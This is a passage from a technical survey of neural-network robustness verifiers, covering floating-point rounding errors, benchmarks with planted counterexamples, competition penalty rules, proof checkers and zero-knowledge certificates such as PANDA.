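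The formula shows why the manipulated weights fail. Adding 10⁶ to 128 neurons gives a vector of length about 1.1 × 10⁷. Multiplying that length by 129 × 2⁻²⁴ gives about 87. The error bound is this number times the size of the output weights, which is far larger than a normal margin. Murray's certifier rejected every known counterexample and certified nothing on the manipulated networks at the standard radii.

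Murray also speeds up the Dafny certifier's Gram iteration. The new version runs the time-consuming matrix products in double precision, bounds the rounding error of each product and adds that bound when undoing the squarings. It takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, and the result for each layer matches the exact computation to within a relative error of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, though not the Python program that implements it. The theory covers ReLU but not tanh or sigmoid, whose computed values are themselves rounded. It allows any order of addition, but not hardware-specific shortcuts that depart from the standard rounding rules.

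### The cost in certificates

Accounting for rounding makes the certifier reject some inputs that it would accept in exact arithmetic. Before deployment, it can recover some of these by also running the network in double precision. The measured difference between the two runs, plus a tiny bound on the double-precision error, replaces a pessimistic estimate at x₀. The measured lengths of the hidden vectors also tighten r. Murray reports these shares of test inputs certified:

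| Network | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | Single precision with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 27 percentage points without measurements. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about 1, so network size does not explain the loss. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the allowance Lε grows with the certified radius, and CIFAR-10 has long inputs and a small radius. Its ratio of input length to radius is about 207, compared with 35 for the EMNIST network.

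Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding in the network. ERAN's GPU component, GPUPoly, propagates linear bounds with outward rounding. It also widens every product to the next representable number to cover the network's rounding. In single precision, these allowances and the analysis's own rounding build up through the layers.

Murray therefore also tested an adjusted version, which does its own arithmetic in double precision but still allows for single-precision rounding in the network's products. It undercounts rounding in the additions, so the comparison favours ERAN. The figures are the shares of images both classified correctly and certified, and Murray's single-precision column includes measurements:

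| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, single | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, adjusted | GPUPoly, shipped single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

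Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the adjusted GPUPoly took 92 to 547 on a data-centre GPU. GPUPoly also had the easier task of certifying a box that fits inside Murray's ball. However, all of these networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which suits Murray's method, so the gap could be smaller or reversed on networks trained in other ways. Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in double precision, and neither could certify anything in half precision.

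### Constraint solving with outward rounding

Continuous constraint solvers have used outward rounding for decades. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, which Tsao and Talbot presented at a workshop in July 2026, applies this approach to neural networks on GPUs in a solver called JET. JET gives each neuron an interval and treats the network's equations as constraints, then adds the constraint that the network's answer is wrong. It narrows the intervals by working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs. If any interval becomes empty, that part of the input region contains no adversarial example. Otherwise JET tests the midpoint and splits the region in two.

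Tsao and Talbot tested JET and four other verifiers on nine small benchmark problems, with a limit of five minutes each. They switched off the attacks that some tools normally run first. α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU both wrongly reported that two networks with real counterexamples were safe. PyRAT guarantees sound rounding only on a CPU, because PyTorch gives no control over rounding on GPUs. PyRAT's CPU version finished only one problem within the time limit.

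JET made no mistakes, but this is weak evidence that it is sound. It found the two counterexamples and ran out of time on the other seven problems, so it never certified a network as safe. The experiment also does not show whether rounding caused the other tools' errors. JET's constraints describe the network in exact arithmetic, so a proof from JET would still need a separate bound on rounding error in the deployed network.

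### How much rounding matters

For an ordinary network in single or double precision, rounding errors are mostly too small to matter. Murray found no false certificate for any ordinary test image at the standard radii, and the counterexamples found elsewhere had radii at least 70,000 times smaller. A developer who trained the network and has no reason to suspect its weights can expect few, if any, false certificates from rounding.

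The manipulated networks show that whether this expectation holds depends on the weights. The exact certifier cannot distinguish them from the originals because it does not account for the size of the numbers that the network has to round. A buyer who certifies a supplier's network therefore needs a rounding bound, which reduces the share of MNIST images certified by at most 0.24 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the reduction is large enough that a developer might reasonably prefer to deploy in double precision. Half precision is poorly suited to certification even without an attacker, since its natural counterexamples are thousands of times larger than those in single precision.

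Missing the extremum usually causes a much larger error than rounding does. On the earlier quartic q, gradient ascent fell short of the peak by 0.998, whereas evaluating q at the correct peak gives a rounding error of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁵ in double. A verifier can also bound the rounding error in advance from the number of operations and the size of the values, which it cannot do for a missed peak.

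## Testing and proving that a verifier is sound

A verifier that misses a maximum certifies more inputs than it should, so its error looks like an improvement in a table of results. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, certified every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no competitor found a counterexample to any of them. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

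Ladner and colleagues report a similar result from 2026, in which ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, certified all 200 vision-transformer problems and α,β-CROWN came second with 123. Again, no tool found a counterexample. ACT may simply have better bounds for transformers, but the results can't show whether it does because nobody knows the right answers.

### Attacking certified inputs

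Any adversarial example inside a certified region proves the certificate wrong, whatever caused the error. Developers can therefore test a verifier without knowing how it works, by searching the regions it certifies for adversarial examples.

A failed attack still doesn't prove that a certificate is correct, because the attack can get stuck at the same local maximum as the verifier's search. In the earlier example of the quartic q with margin 1 − q(x), an attack that starts from x = −1 stops at the lower peak and misses the counterexample to the false certificate, which an attack that starts from 0 finds by climbing the higher peak.

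Attacks also miss wrong bounds when slack elsewhere in the verifier makes up for them. Checking each neuron separately is more sensitive. ACT does this by running the network on sample inputs and comparing each neuron's value with the bounds it has computed. In the quartic example, q exceeds the wrong upper bound of 0.517 on 35 per cent of the interval, so a few random inputs would expose the error even if the margin were 2 − q(x), for which the certificate is true despite the wrong bound. But if the bound were 10⁻⁸ too low, only about one random input in 33,000 would expose the error.

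### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built test problems that no sound verifier can certify. They trained 26 small networks on random inputs with random labels. For ten inputs per network, they chose a nearby point, close to a corner of the allowed box, where the network should give the wrong answer. Training then pursued two goals:

1. At each planted point, the wrong class's output should exceed the right one's by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find.
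2. Elsewhere in the box, the answer should be right. In each round, a gradient attack looks for a new counterexample and training corrects the network there. Correcting one point tended to spoil earlier corrections, so training also reuses the points from the last 300 rounds.

Ten more inputs per network have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every problem has one.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the planted problems much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, and discarded every problem where an attack succeeded. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained, so a cross-check using these attacks would miss a false certificate on any of those 206 problems. On two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs, while the boxes extended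 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

The verifiers issued these false certificates:

| Verifier | False certificates | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh and vision transformers |
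| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The last two did not support the vision transformers, which account for 20 of the 206 problems.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use. It treated every average-pooling window as moving by its own width. When a window moved by a different amount, the library computed wrong bounds without a warning. Comparing the two tools with each other could have missed this bug, because they share the faulty code. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors came from the link to Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

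A verifier can also pass this test by being too loose to certify anything. PyRAT certified only 25 per cent of the ordinary problems on the simplest convolutional networks, so its clean record there is weaker evidence of soundness than it would be for a tighter tool.

### How the competition penalises wrong answers

The benchmark entered the competition in 2025 with 50 problems. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples to all 50. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, certified 18 of them and NeuralSAT certified 12. Neither lost points for this in the main ranking.

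The reason was that a rival's counterexample counts against a proof only if it passes the organisers' check. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published a second ranking that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In that ranking, CORA's penalties rose by 18 and NeuralSAT's by 12.

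The strict rule produced other contradictions. On a set of 200 colour-image problems, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, received credit for 190 proofs and took first place. α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same set, so on at least 19 problems NNV got credit for a proof and α,β-CROWN for a counterexample. With the tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties and its score on this benchmark fell from 100 to 0. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors, though the organisers don't identify a cause.

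SobolBox, which relies on sampling, reported 795 of 1,080 text-classification problems as safe. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 and found only 433 safe. At least 362 of SobolBox's proofs therefore conflict with α,β-CROWN's answers, but the strict check penalised only 21.

| Tool | Penalties in 2025, strict | Penalties in 2025, with tolerance | Penalties in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
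| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong, because a property that holds exactly may fail once its limits are relaxed. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers recompute the output in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of violating the property by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but the counterexample can't count against a rival's proof. This protects correct proofs, but it also leaves a false certificate unpenalised when every counterexample found is within that tolerance.

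The penalty counts overstate the number of false certificates because they also include violations reported without a valid counterexample. Most of Agate's 955 penalties are probably of this second kind, since it received no credit for a counterexample on any benchmark, and its 661 penalties on the text-classification problems nearly match the 662 violations that the leading tools found there. The published totals don't separate the two kinds of penalty for NeuralSAT or nnenum either.

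The penalty is also limited, because a tool with negative points on a benchmark scores zero there, and further false certificates don't lower that score.

Another competition benchmark, by Edoardo Manino, is built so that the correct answers are known. It encodes 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, as ReLU networks, and each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution. SobolBox received 33 penalties on this benchmark in 2025. In 2026 it certified none of the problems and found 49 of the 50 counterexamples.

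### Proofs that a separate program can check

Tests reveal only the faults that affect the test problems. A verifier can instead supply a proof with each certificate for a separate program, the checker, to examine. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one because it needs no search. For example, finding the best upper line for tanh takes a search, but confirming that a given line is valid takes at most four evaluations. The search program doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects the line if the search missed a peak.

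*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are complex programs written for speed, and that proving their code correct is usually impractical. Proving a small checker correct is more realistic.

Marabou can produce such proofs for ReLU and several other piecewise-linear functions. Take the network from the first section with the margin 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1. To prove that the margin is always positive, suppose that it is zero or less somewhere, and split the problem at x = 0:

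| Case | Margin | What a counterexample needs | Limit on x | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | 1.5 − x | x ≥ 1.5 | −x ≥ −1 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| x ≤ 0 | 1.5 + x | −x ≥ 1.5 | x ≥ −1 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |

Both sums are impossible, so there is no counterexample. The Farkas lemma guarantees that if linear inequalities have no common solution, some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, is a contradiction. Here every weight is 1.

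For larger networks, the cases form a tree. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker that goes through this tree, confirms that each step follows a permitted rule and checks the contradiction at the end of every branch. If rounding errors made the solver's proof wrong on one branch, the check fails there and the user gets a warning. A second solver can then supply a new proof for that branch alone.

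Proofs of robustness can be very long. A proof that splits on n undecided ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ branches. A single input is enough to prove that a network is not robust, but there may be no comparably short proof that it is. A method that always produced short proofs of robustness would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory.

Marabou's original checker was itself a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including its use of the Farkas lemma. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), offered several checking modes because greater reliability usually made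 checking slower. The competition's organisers want to require proofs eventually, but did not in 2026.

### Machine-checked formulas for activation functions

Developers can also prove a relaxation formula once, for every interval and slope, instead of checking each line. For the lower line αx under ReLU, with α between 0 and 1, the gap ReLU(x) − αx is never negative, because it equals (1 − α)x when x ≥ 0 and −αx when x < 0. A proof assistant, which accepts a theorem only if every step follows from its rules, would accept this argument. It would reject the same argument for α = 1.5, the slope that produced a false bound earlier, because 1 − α is then negative.

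A missing candidate would cause a similar failure, because nobody can prove a candidate set complete if it omits the kink where the maximum lies. Confusing arctan with artanh would make the proof fail too, since the resulting point doesn't solve the equation.

Existing machine-checked work mostly avoids curved activation functions. Tobler and colleagues' Dafny certifier and Murray's Rocq proofs cover ReLU but not tanh. The four-point theorem covers tanh, sigmoid and arctan, but Zhong and colleagues' proof of it is not machine-checked.

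### Certificates in zero knowledge

PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues released in August 2026, combines an untrusted search with a checker that has no access to the network's weights. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and all of CROWN's intermediate results, which keeps them secret but prevents the company from changing them while it constructs the proof.

For digit classifiers, the measured costs on one processor core were:

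| Layers | Neurons per hidden layer | Activation | CROWN alone | Producing the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | ReLU | 0.0001 s | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| 3 | 1,024 | ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 | 1,024 | ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| 4 | 1,024 | Sigmoid | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| 4 | 1,024 | Tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

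Checking a proof takes at least 20 times longer than running CROWN, so anyone allowed to see the weights would do better to rerun CROWN. PANDA's advantage is that its protocols can keep the weights secret, but the code behind these figures does not yet do so because it uses simpler versions of them. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the full versions would increase the proving time by only a small constant factor.

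Rounding is the main gap in PANDA's proof. PANDA stores numbers as scaled integers and proves that it rounded each one down correctly. For example, to shorten 1.234, stored as 1234, to two decimals, it proves that 1234 = 10 × 123 + 4, with a remainder between 0 and 9, and returns 1.23. This shows that the program followed its rounding rule, but an upper bound must be rounded up, so 1.234 should have become 1.24.

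The published tests of PANDA would not reveal false certificates, because Zhong and colleagues ran it only on images that CROWN had already certified. PANDA certified all of them, but the tests could not show whether it would also wrongly certify an image that CROWN rejects. A competing system, Azkaban, uses interval analysis to prove that its rounding is sound, but its proofs are larger and take longer to produce.

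### Faults caught and assumptions left

| Method | Missed candidate | Wrong formula | Coding error | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on certified inputs | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | rarely |
| Planted counterexamples | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | rarely |
| Samples compared with each neuron's bounds | if the error is large | if the error is large | if the error is large | rarely |
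| Proof with a separate checker | yes | yes | yes, outside the checker | yes, if the checker's arithmetic is safe |
| Machine-checked formula | yes | yes | only if the proof covers the code | only if the theorem models rounding |
| PANDA | yes | yes | yes, outside PANDA's own checks | no |

Every proof depends on axioms and on some software that nobody has verified, such as the compiler or the proof assistant. Tobler and colleagues' certifier also relies on a few standard theorems without proving them, and nobody has proved that Murray's Python program matches the theory. PANDA depends on nobody being able to break its cryptography.

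The program that reads the network and the property is another weak point. Until 2026, the competition's format for properties had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The new version has a formal grammar and shared parsers. If a verifier misreads how far a pooling window moves and passes the misread network to the checker, the checker can accept a valid proof about the wrong network. The checker should therefore read the original file itself.

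The proof must also apply to the network that people use. A proof in exact arithmetic applies to a deployed network only with a separate bound on rounding error. PANDA's commitment fixes the weights that the company certified, but a customer who sends an image to the company's server also needs evidence that the server uses those weights. Other zero-knowledge systems can prove that an individual answer came from a committed network, but this requires additional computation.
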